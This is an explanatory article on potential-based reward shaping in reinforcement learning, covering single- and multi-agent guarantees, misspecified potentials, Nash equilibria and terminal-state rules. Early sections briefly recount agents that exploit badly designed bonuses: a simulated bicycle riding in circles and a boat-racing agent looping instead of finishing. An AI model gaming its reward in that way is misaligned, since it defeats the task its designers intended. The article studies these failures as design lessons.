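# Potential-based reward shaping with wrong domain assumptions in multi-agent learning

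## What are reward shaping, potential functions and multi-agent learning?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds an extra reward to the task's own reward to guide learning. The extra reward is based on what the designer believes about the task, for instance that a position near the exit of a maze is better than one far from it. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer expresses this belief as a potential function, which gives every situation a score, and rewards the learner according to changes in the score.

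If the belief encoded in the potential function is false, a single learner usually learns more slowly. When several learners share an environment, the false belief can also affect which of several stable patterns of behaviour they settle into, and some of these patterns give every learner a lower reward than other patterns do.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers call the learner an agent. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s'. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and the agent tries to find a policy that collects the most reward over time. A reward that arrives k steps later counts for only γ^k of its size, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. This kind of problem, defined by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, is called a Markov decision process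 (MDP).

The value of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. Q(s,a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a textbook-length overview of the field, gives the example of a column of five cells in which the agent can move up or down. The episode stops when the agent reaches either end, but only the bottom end gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor γ = 0, only the cell next to the goal has any value. With γ = 1, moving up from the middle cell is worth as much as moving down, because the agent can still turn round and reach the goal for the same total. With γ = 0.9, the best attainable values of the three inner cells, from top to bottom, are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so an agent that follows rising values takes the shortest path.

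The agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. Q-learning, the algorithm behind much of the work on shaping, keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action and corrects an entry after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in the new state. The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action, add up to a new estimate of the action's value. The whole bracket is the difference between this estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference that the agent adds to the old estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries another at random because it can't learn about actions it never takes.

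### Rare rewards

In Murphy's column, with every estimate at zero and a learning rate of 1, the first episode to reach the goal changes only the table entry for the last step, which rises to 1. The entry for the step before it rises to 0.9 in the second episode, and the top inner cell gets its value of 0.81 in the third. The reward spreads back one cell per episode, so a corridor of a hundred cells needs a hundred successful episodes. Before the first of these, the agent has to find the goal by chance.

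The Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes a harder problem, in which an agent learned to balance a simulated bicycle by controlling the handlebars and leaning to either side. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over, and it fell about 500 times, on average, before it could keep its balance for 1,000 seconds. Randløv attributed the slow learning partly to the sparse feedback, but also saw a great advantage in such feedback, because the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which are bad, and doesn't need to know the right action.

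Reward shaping gives up some of that advantage to speed up learning. The designer adds an extra reward F, based on their idea of what good progress looks like, and the update uses r + F instead of r. The agent then gets feedback long before it first reaches the goal, but that feedback includes any mistakes the designer has made.

### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it gained reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

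The next year, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to extra rewards that were not differences in potential. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplified the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring positions gains 1 on every round trip. With no discounting and no time limit, it can collect more this way than by reaching the goal.

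The failure still occurred after its cause was known. DeepMind (2020) described a boat-racing game in which the designers gave the agent an extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. This made going round in circles, rather than finishing the race, the best policy.

### Potential-based shaping

The repair is to charge for lost progress exactly what the agent received for making it. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), the potential, which says how promising the state is believed to be. The extra reward for moving from s to s' is then

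F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses in its own updates. In Klassen's toy problem the four positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now carries a penalty of 3. Over any round trip the bonuses and penalties cancel, and the agent is left with the ordinary cost of the steps it has wasted. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this form leaves the best policies of a single agent unchanged.

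Klassen's slides suggest that the ideal potential of each state is its true value under the best policy, and Murphy's column shows why. If the three inner cells have potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the two ends have 0, every correct move yields a total reward of exactly zero. For example, the shaping reward for moving from the top inner cell to the middle one is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. A move in the wrong direction yields an immediate loss, such as 0.171 for going from the middle cell back up. An agent whose estimates all start at zero needs to make each mistake only once, and it no longer has to wait for the reward to spread back from the goal.

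Designers don't know the true values, or there would be nothing left to learn, so in practice Φ is a guess at them. Klassen shows an example from the original paper for a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The guess is −d/0.8, where d is the number of squares to the goal, counted along rows and columns. This is crude, but Ng, Harada and Russell found that potentials built from distances and subgoals could cut learning time substantially.

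### Several learners at once

Learning with more than one agent is usually modelled as a stochastic game. The game has a shared set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a transition rule in which the next state depends on the joint action, the combination of all the agents' actions. Each agent receives its own reward, which may differ from the others' rewards.

In multi-agent learning, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so "the best policy" is not well defined on its own. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but its outcome can still be poor.

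Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, illustrated the point with a game for two agents that always receive the same reward. One agent chooses between actions a0 and a1, the other between b0 and b1. With the numbers 10 and 5 in place of their general symbols, each agent receives:

| | b0 | b1 |
|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 10 | 0 |
| **a1** | 0 | 5 |

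The pair (a0, b0) is an equilibrium, since either agent would drop from 10 to 0 by switching alone. The pair (a1, b1) is also an equilibrium. Both agents would prefer 10 to the 5 they get there, but an agent that switches alone gets 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a bad equilibrium, each player gains by abandoning the outcome that is better for both. Here, by contrast, the best outcome is stable once the agents have found it. The difficulty is equilibrium selection, meaning which equilibrium the learning agents settle on.

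Claus and Boutilier distinguished two kinds of learner. Independent learners run ordinary Q-learning on their own actions and ignore the other agents. Joint-action learners estimate a value for every combination of actions and count how often the other agents have chosen each action. Joint-action learners use more information, but they must observe what the other agents do, and their tables grow quickly. With ten agents and two actions each, a joint-action learner stores 1,024 action values per state, compared with 2 for an independent learner. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, noted that applications in complex systems most often use independent learners for these reasons, and concentrated on them.

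An independent learner is simple, but its environment seems to change for no visible reason, because the same action in the same state begins to have different results as the other agents learn. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy no longer applies, since it assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed.

Early experience can then determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose the second agent in the game above plays b0 with probability p. The first agent earns 10p on average from a0 and 5(1 − p) from a1, so a0 looks better only if p is above one third. If both agents begin by choosing at random, p is one half and the good equilibrium has the advantage. But if their early play favours a1 and b1 strongly enough, each agent will learn to prefer the inferior action, and playing it will reinforce the other agent's preference.

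When the payoffs give no reason to prefer one equilibrium, chance determines which one the agents reach. In 1998, Claus and Boutilier ran the game with a payoff of 10 at both equilibria, and over 100 trials the independent learners reached each about half the time. Joint-action learners coordinated only a little faster. They could distinguish the combinations of actions, but they still chose by averaging over what they expected the other agent to do.

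In a game with several states, a shaping reward can also bias early play by changing which states the agents seek out first. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, but showed in a six-state coordination game that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

### What a potential takes for granted

A domain assumption is anything the designer takes to be true of the environment, the task or the other agents when writing the potential. A false or incomplete assumption results in a misspecified potential. Such mistakes come in several kinds, which small variations on the grid problems in Klassen's slides can illustrate.

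One kind of wrong assumption is a wrong map. The distance-based potential for the grid assumes that the way to the goal is open. If the agent starts four squares from the goal with a wall in between, it may have to take a 14-step route, with five steps sideways, four forward past the wall and five back. The potential at the start is −5, but the same rule applied to the real route would give −17.5. Without discounting, shaping subtracts 1.25 from the agent's reward for each step away from the goal and adds 1.25 for each step towards it. The detour therefore begins with five penalties in a row. The next nine steps more than make up for them, but the agent finds this out only if it keeps going.

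The designer can also get the task wrong by leaving out a goal, even if the map is accurate. In a second grid, the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before it goes to the exit, and a sensible potential rises with each flag. If the designer's list leaves out flag 3, then after flag 2 the potential draws the agent straight towards flag 4, which it cannot yet collect, and gives no reward for the detour to flag 3 that would make flag 4 available.

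The last kind of wrong assumption, that the agent acts alone, can arise only with several learners. Suppose two agents share a grid with two flags, and the team's reward depends on how soon it collects both. Each agent's potential rises as that agent approaches the nearest uncollected flag. If the two start side by side, both earn bonuses for heading to the same flag, and one of them makes a wasted trip. Yet the potential has the walls and flags in the right places, and it would have worked well for either agent alone.

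## What does potential-based shaping guarantee when the potential is wrong?

Potential-based shaping leaves the solutions of the game unchanged even if the designer is wrong about the map, the task or the other agents. The added reward, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), changes an agent's total reward from a given starting state by the same amount whatever the agent does, so any two policies compare as they did before. This holds for any potential, even one filled with random numbers.

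### The telescoping sum

Suppose an agent passes through the states s0, s1, s2 and so on without end, and receives the reward r0 for its first step, r1 for its second and so on. Its return is the discounted total

G = r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + …

Shaping adds γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0) to the reward of the first step, γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1) to the second, and so on. After discounting, these additions come to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + [γ²Φ(s2) − γΦ(s1)] + [γ³Φ(s3) − γ²Φ(s2)] + …

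Every state after the first contributes twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and both terms carry the same power of γ. They cancel in pairs, and mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps only γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves

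G' = G − Φ(s0)

where G' is the return with shaping. (If episodes stop, the first term does not vanish by itself, and the designer needs a rule for terminal states.)

The derivation does not require Φ to be accurate. It requires only that Φ assign a bounded number to each state and that the agent not choose its starting state. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points depends on the points and not on the path between them. The shaping terms cancel even when Φ is wrong, as long as Φ gives a state the same value every time the agent visits it.

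### A false potential on a three-state path

Three positions, A, B and C, lie in a row. The agent starts in A, where it can stay or move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to C. Entering C gives a reward of 10, and the agent then stays there forever. No other step gives a reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

Now suppose the designer has the map the wrong way round and takes A for the best place to be, with Φ(A) = 20, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(C) = 0. Three ways of behaving give these totals:

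| Behaviour | Original return | Discounted shaping | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | −20 | −11 |
| A, B, A, B, C | 7.29 | −20 | −12.71 |
| Stay in A for ever | 0 | −20 | −20 |

On the direct route, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11 for moving to B and −10 for moving to C, which is −9 after one step of discounting, so the total is −20. An agent that stays in A receives 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 at every step, and with discounting these rewards (−2, −1.8, −1.62 and so on) also add up to −20. The direct route is still 9 better than staying and 1.71 better than dithering.

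The immediate rewards are still misleading. Moving to B gives −11 and staying gives −2, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would stay. The false potential affects the agent's choices until the agent learns the long-run totals.

If the designer reverses the signs, so that Φ(A) = −20 and Φ(B) = −10, each step spent in A earns 2, which looks like a reward for idleness. Loops can earn shaping reward, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common misstatement that they earn none. An agent can't raise its total shaping reward by looping, though, because every other course of action earns the same amount in the long run. The direct route earns 11 for the first move and 10 for the second, which comes to 20 after discounting. An agent that never leaves A also earns 20 after discounting.

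### The theorem for one agent

When the environment involves chance, a policy leads to many possible sequences of states, and its value is the average of their returns. All the sequences begin in the same state, so shaping lowers each return, and hence the average, by the same Φ(s). For every policy and every state,

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

where the dashes mark values in the shaped task. The action a does not appear in the subtracted term, so the ranking of the actions in each state stays the same.

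Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that every optimal policy of the shaped task is also optimal in the original task, and vice versa. The slides by Klassen give a proof that works directly on the optimal values. These satisfy the Bellman equation

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s',a') ]

in which E stands for the average over possible next states. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the bracket, gives

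Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s',a') − Φ(s')) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The optimal values of the shaped task are therefore the original ones minus the potential.

Shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, as Klassen points out, because the identity holds for every policy, not only the best ones. A policy whose shaped return is 0.5 below the best shaped return also has an original return 0.5 below the best original return. This matters in practice because training usually stops before the agent finds an exact optimum.

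The idea is older than its use in machine learning. Lecture notes titled *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, and Ng, Harada and Russell with adding a partial converse, which concerns extra rewards that do not have the potential-based form.

### What necessity means

Ng, Harada and Russell showed that the potential-based form is also necessary, in a particular sense. If a designer adds any other kind of transition reward, there is some environment in which the addition makes a bad policy optimal. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless too, but it adds no guidance.)

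*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) adapts a construction from the original proof that shows how to find an environment where a faulty bonus changes the optimal policy. In an example with three states, the agent can go from s1 straight to s3, or it can go to s2 and then to s3, where it stays. The faulty bonus is a reward of 1 for every change of state, with γ = 0.9. The direct route earns a bonus of 1 and the detour earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, a difference of 0.9. Suppose the task itself gives half that difference, 0.45, for the direct route and nothing for the detour. The direct route is then better by 0.45 in the original task, but with the bonus it earns 1.45 against 1.9, so the detour is better by 0.45.

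The same method works whenever a bonus gives different totals for two routes between the same end points, because there is always a possible true reward that favors the route with the smaller bonus by less than the difference. A potential-based bonus creates no such difference. With any Φ, the two routes above earn the same total bonus once the agent has settled in s3 for good.

Necessity is thus a claim about the whole range of possible environments, so a bonus of another form may do no harm in a particular task, and a designer who knows the task well may be able to show this. Bahrpeyma describes several families of extra reward that preserve the optimal policies under additional conditions. In one, the agent receives a bonus for exploring and must give all of it back, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends.

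The original theorem that shaping must be potential-based assumes the designer knows nothing about the environment's rules, including whether the agent can jump from any state to any other. This makes it a weak basis for advice about real tasks, where designers know at least that a robot cannot jump between distant places. Jenner and colleagues closed much of this gap by proving that the potential-based form remains necessary when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible but is unsure about the rest, as on a grid with unknown walls. Their proof requires that, for any two states that might follow the present one, the agent could have separate actions leading to them. A designer who is unsure about the map therefore has a good reason to keep to potential-based shaping.

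### Several agents

If all the agents in a stochastic game except one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent can treat them as part of an environment with unchanging rules, so it faces an ordinary MDP. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that this reduction is exact as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed but fails when they are learning at the same time.

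The definition of a Nash equilibrium only ever compares policies against frozen opponents. The single-agent result can therefore be applied to one agent at a time. Write π for a joint policy, which consists of one policy for each agent, and Φi for the potential of agent i. Then

Vi'(s; π) = Vi(s; π) − Φi(s)

for every joint policy. An agent that considers abandoning its equilibrium policy compares two values, and shaping has lowered both by Φi(s). If the change did not pay before, it does not pay now. Devlin and Kudenko proved in this way that the Nash equilibria of the game stay the same however many agents receive shaping. The designer can shape one agent and leave the rest alone, or give each agent a different potential with its own mistakes. One agent's potential can place the exit in the north and another's in the south.

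Lu and colleagues, whose article was under review when Devlin and Kudenko's appeared, reached the same conclusion in a different way. They began with the equilibrium condition in a single state, which compares averages over the agents' joint actions. Subtracting Φi(s) from both sides doesn't change the comparison, and because the joint actions' probabilities add up to 1, they could move the subtraction inside each average. They then showed that the resulting action values solve the equations of the shaped game, much as in the single-agent proof.

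They also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, which Devlin and Kudenko had not done. They claim only that if the extra rewards are not potential-based, "there may exist" transitions and rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original game. The proof uses the three-state construction above, with player 1 choosing the route and the other players' actions having no effect, so it demonstrates the single-agent danger within a game. The result does not show how common such games are, or whether a particular bonus will do damage in a particular game.

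### Gains from deviating and total reward

The equation for Vi' implies more than an unchanged list of equilibria, because shaping preserves the size of every difference as well as its sign. The coordination game from the introduction, in which both agents receive 10 at one equilibrium and 5 at the other, makes this easy to check. Let the game end after one joint action, in a state with a potential of 0. Suppose the first agent's potential for the starting state is 3 and the second agent's is −4. Shaping then subtracts 3 from all of the first agent's payoffs and adds 4 to all of the second agent's:

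| | b0 | b1 |
|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 7, 14 | −3, 4 |
| **a1** | −3, 4 | 2, 9 |

At (a0, b0) either agent still loses exactly 10 by switching alone, and at (a1, b1) it still loses exactly 5. If an agent could gain 0.2 by deviating from a joint policy that is not quite an equilibrium, it could also gain 0.2 in the shaped game. Shaping therefore preserves approximate equilibria as well as exact ones, which matters because learning agents often reach only approximate equilibria.

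The sum of the agents' returns behaves in the same way. Adding up the equation over all agents gives

Σ Vi'(s; π) = Σ Vi(s; π) − Σ Φi(s)

and the subtracted sum does not depend on the joint policy. In the example, the totals of 20, 10 and 0 become 21, 11 and 1. The better equilibrium is still better by 10. A false potential cannot make the poor equilibrium as good as the other one, and a well-chosen potential cannot improve it either.

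Shaping does change comparisons between agents. The two agents received equal rewards in the original game, but in the shaped game the second appears to earn twice as much as the first at (a0, b0). Measuring how well a group is doing, or how fairly it shares its rewards, therefore requires the original rewards.

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, give a weaker condition for preserving the equilibria. Their method replaces the task's reward with one that a program learns during training. They proved that if the new reward ranks all sequences of states and actions in the same order as the old one, each agent keeps its best responses to frozen opponents and the game keeps its equilibria. The proof requires an environment without chance. For example, if three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10, an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth 5 on average, which is better than a certain 4. If the new reward raises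 the 4 to 6, the order is the same but the certain outcome is now better. Opponents that choose at random also introduce chance, so the proof doesn't extend to equilibria that need them. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it preserves the differences in value between outcomes.

### Shaping as a set of initial estimates

Shaping can still influence learning even though it leaves all these comparisons unchanged. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning with a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the table's initial estimates and then learning from the original reward alone.

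Take two learners. L starts from a table Q0 and receives shaping rewards. L' receives none, but starts from Q0(s,a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proved by induction that if both go through the same experiences, every entry changes by the same amount in both tables. At the start no entry has changed. Now suppose the changes have been equal so far, and call the change in each entry Δ(s,a). When the next experience arrives, the error that L corrects is

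r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q0(s',a') + Δ(s',a')] − Q0(s,a) − Δ(s,a)

and the error that L' corrects is

r + γ max [Q0(s',a') + Φ(s') + Δ(s',a')] − Q0(s,a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s,a)

Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so we can take it out of the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. The changes therefore remain equal after this experience and, by induction, after every later one.

The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. An agent whose choices depend only on the differences between its estimates will therefore choose each action with the same probability with either table. This includes an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, and one that usually does but otherwise picks at random.

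On the three-state path, let L start with zeros and L' with 20 for both actions in A and 10 for both actions in B, with a learning rate of 0.5. If the first step is from A to B, L receives a shaping reward of −11 and lowers its estimate for moving from 0 to −5.5. L' starts with an estimate of 20 for moving, but the discounted value of B is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its error is also −11 and its estimate falls to 14.5. Both now rate staying in A 5.5 higher than moving. If the agent returns to A and always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will stay there for seven steps. Each stay lowers the L' estimate for staying by 5%, and that estimate falls below 14.5 only after the seventh. The false potential acts as an initial belief that A is worth 20, and the agent has to spend time in A to correct it.

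Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several independent learners by recording the actions and rewards of all n agents in each experience, along with the old and new states. The induction step compares a shaped agent i with an unshaped version that starts from the corresponding estimates. The other agents' actions affect agent i's reward and next state, but both versions receive the same reward and reach the same next state, so their errors are again equal. Replacing the shaped version with the unshaped one also makes no difference to the other agents, so the group will settle on the same joint policies with the same probabilities.

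The equivalence also explains why shaping had no effect on choices in the one-step game above. The potential can influence behaviour only through differences between states. That game has a single decision state, so the potential adds the same constant to all of an agent's initial estimates.

Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for every learning rule, for neural networks, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their estimates. According to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the whole potential changed how well shaping worked for agents with neural networks, although in theory such a constant only shifts all returns equally.

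### Potentials that change during training

A designer who discovers a mistake may want to correct the potential while the agents are still learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that this is allowed if the extra reward for moving from s at time t to s' at time t' is

F = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t)

When the potential changes over time, the shaping reward must use the potential each state had when the agent arrived there. The term added on arriving in a state then cancels the term subtracted on leaving it, so the return still changes only by −Φ(s0,t0). The optimal policies of a single agent and the Nash equilibria of a game stay the same.

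The equivalence with initial estimates does not hold when the potential changes during training, because a table filled in before training cannot reflect the change. In the three-state path, suppose the potential of B has risen from 10 to 16 by the time the agent first moves there. The shaping reward is 0.9 × 16 − 20 = −5.6, and L lowers its estimate for moving by 2.8. L', which started from the old potentials, lowers its estimate by 5.5. The difference between the two tables is no longer the same for all actions in A, and the learners begin to behave differently. If the potentials do not change again, L leaves A after three stays instead of seven.

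This proof contradicted some researchers' view that an agent's policy could not settle until its shaping rewards had settled. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko tested shaping rewards that never settled, using a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. In one condition, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a state. In the other, it drew the potential between 0 and the agent's distance from the goal, which on average favoured moving away. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, agents in both conditions learned the 41-step route, but they took longer than agents without shaping. Agents did worse with the first potential than with the second. Devlin and Kudenko suggest that the second potential contained some useful information by accident, because moving away from the goal is sometimes correct in a maze.

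In 2026 Bahrpeyma narrowed the claim by distinguishing potentials that follow a schedule from potentials computed from the learner's own estimates or memory. The guarantee holds for a scheduled potential if time is treated as part of the state. For a potential computed from the learner's estimates or memory, the guarantee would apply only to an enlarged process that includes the learner's internal state, and Bahrpeyma argues against presenting it as a guarantee about the original task.

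### Speed, safety and the choice of equilibrium

All these theorems compare policies. They do not describe how an agent learns a good policy, which is the process that a wrong potential harms.

The delay depends on the direction of the error. In the three-state path, a potential that was too high for A delayed the agent by seven steps. If the designer instead wrongly thinks B is bad and sets Φ(B) = −10 and the other two potentials to 0, the agent's estimate for moving to B falls from 0 to −4.5 after the first move there, while its estimate for staying in A remains at 0 however long it stays. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimate will never leave A again, and one that explores at random has to reach B again by chance, perhaps several times. Wiewiora concluded from earlier work that when initial estimates are below the true values, the time needed to find a goal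 can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In deterministic environments, estimates that are too high keep this growth polynomial, which is far slower.

The theorems also do not limit what happens during training. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot mistakes a staircase for a ramp and gives the top step a high potential. The penalty for falling is part of the original reward, so the best policy still avoids the stairs. But early in training the robot will go to the stairs more often than it would without shaping, and it learns about the penalty by falling. With several agents, one agent's false potential can expose the others to such losses even if their own potentials are accurate.

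For a single Q-learner, these problems are temporary. If it keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rate and exploration decline suitably, its estimates converge to the true values regardless of where they started. Independent learners have no such guarantee, and by the time one of them has corrected a false belief, the others may have adapted to the behaviour it caused. Because shaping is equivalent to setting initial Q-values, a potential acts as an initial belief, and Devlin and Kudenko cite a 1998 finding by Wellman and Hu that the joint policy of a group of learners was highly sensitive to such beliefs.

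If a false potential leads the agents to settle on (a1, b1) in a longer task that ends in the coordination game above, the theorems still hold, because (a1, b1) was already an equilibrium before shaping.

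## When does the guarantee fail to apply?

The guarantee fails when an agent can keep shaping reward that it should have lost. With potential-based shaping, an agent receives γΦ(s') for arriving in state s' and loses Φ(s') when it leaves one step later. The theorems hold because these amounts cancel after discounting. Episodes that end, weights that change during training, potentials learned from advice and some common deep learning practices can all prevent them from cancelling. Some of these failures do serious damage only if the designer's beliefs are wrong, but others can change the best policy even if the potential is exactly right.

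### Episodes that stop

In most experiments, an episode stops when the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of time. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how this affects the telescoping sum. If the episode stops in state sN after N steps, the agent never leaves that state and so never pays its potential back. The shaped return is therefore

G' = G + γ^N Φ(sN) − Φ(s0)

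Φ(s0) is the same for every policy, but the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends, so the leftover term γ^N Φ(sN) can favour one policy over another. In a ten-step episode with γ = 0.9, this term is 35% of Φ(sN).

Grześ gives an example with two goals. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent can enter goal g1 for a reward of 0 or goal g2 for a reward of 100. The designer wrongly prefers g1 and gives it a potential of 1,000, against 10 for g2. With shaping, the agent receives 1000γ for entering g1 and 100 + 10γ for entering g2, so g1 gives the higher return once γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Discount factors in practice are usually far higher. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 900 and 109, and further training can't correct the mistake because g1 is the better choice in the shaped task. If the agent instead had to stay in g1 forever, it would receive −100 at every subsequent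 step, and the discounted sum of these penalties would exactly cancel the 900 it received for entering.

The same thing can happen to the equilibria of a game. Grześ used the six-state coordination game in which Devlin and Kudenko had tested shaping. The first agent's opening move takes both agents to x2 or x3. From x3, every pair of actions leads to x6, where each agent receives 9. From x2, the agents reach x4 and receive 10 each if they choose the same action, but reach x5 and lose 10 each if they choose different ones. No equilibrium of this game ends in x5, since the first agent could take the safe route through x3 instead.

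Now let the episode stop after two steps, and give x5 a potential M and every other state a potential of 0. Grześ showed that a sufficiently large M creates a new equilibrium at x5. With these payoffs, −10 + γM has to be greater than 10, so M has to be greater than 20/γ. With M = 30 and γ = 0.9, each agent's reward for the second step is:

| Final state | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
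| x4 (same action) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| x5 (different actions) | −10 | 27 | 17 |
| x6 (safe route) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In x5, neither agent gains by switching, because it would get 10 instead of 17. The original equilibria also disappear. Either agent can gain 7 by abandoning x4, and the first agent no longer has a reason to take the safe route, since both outcomes from x2 now give it more than 9. This is worse than choosing a poor original equilibrium, because the agents are now learning a different game.

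### Setting the final potential to zero

Grześ fixes this by setting Φ(sN) = 0 for any state where an episode ends. This removes the leftover term and makes the shaping reward for the last step −Φ(sN−1), which cancels the shaping reward the agent still has from earlier steps. In the two-goal example, the agent then receives 0 for g1 and 100 for g2, and in the six-state game, x5 is worth −10 again.

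It is easy to choose a similar rule that doesn't work. Grześ's earlier doctoral thesis proposed a shaping reward of zero for the last step. But the agent then keeps the potential of the last state before the goal, so differences in potential between such states cause the same error. Ng, Harada and Russell's condition applies to shaping rewards for steps out of a goal and doesn't restrict the potential of the goal itself. Grześ writes that Lu and colleagues mentioned the correct rule without justifying it, and that Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 proof did not consider it.

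A perfectly accurate potential satisfies the rule because no reward follows a terminal state, so its true value is zero. But designers often think of a potential as closeness to the goal, which is greatest at the goal, and a sensible potential of this kind can change the best policy. Suppose one goal is two steps away and gives a reward of 10, while another is four steps away and gives 13. With γ = 0.9 they are worth 9 and 9.48, so the agent should choose the farther one. If both goals have a potential of 10, the leftover terms add 8.1 and 6.56, which makes the nearer goal worth 17.1 and the farther one 16.04, so the agent should now choose the nearer one. Grześ notes that without discounting, an equal potential on all goals is harmless because every finished episode adds the same leftover amount.

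In Bahrpeyma's formulation, the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting it to zero is the simplest way to meet this requirement. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extended Grześ's derivation to potentials that can depend on any variables, including the agent's whole history.

When a step limit cuts off an episode, Grześ counts the last state as terminal for that episode, even if the agent could have continued from there. The state keeps its ordinary potential whenever the agent passes through it without being cut off, which is allowed because potentials may change over time.

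However, some learners treat a time limit as an interruption. They add their estimate of the last state's value to the final reward, as if the episode had continued, which is called bootstrapping. In the shaped task the correct estimate is V(sN) − Φ(sN), so the final update contains

γΦ(sN) + γ[V(sN) − Φ(sN)] = γV(sN)

and the potential has already cancelled. Setting Φ(sN) to zero in the shaping reward would then make the agent pay twice. Whether the rule applies at a time limit thus depends on whether the learner bootstraps there.

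Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, set the potential to zero when an episode actually ended but kept its ordinary value when an episode was cut off at the 324-step limit. With γ = 0.99, γ^324 is about 0.04, so they calculated that the leftover terms could change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 0.08 times the largest potential. With a 20-step limit, the leftover term would be 82% of the final potential, which is too large to ignore.

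The zero rule can also produce odd immediate rewards. If potentials are negative, such as minus the distance to the goal, the last step into any terminal state earns a bonus, even if that state is fatal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that this would cause extra deaths early in training and tested the prediction with agents that could step into lava. If potentials are positive, the last step into the goal carries a penalty. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, kept their potentials below 0.9 so that a goal reward of 1 would stay positive after this penalty. Their potential came from a neural network, and they set it to zero at terminal states by hand. Bahrpeyma recommends this for any learned potential, because learning alone does not guarantee that the potential will be zero there.

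### Changing weights and mismatched discount factors

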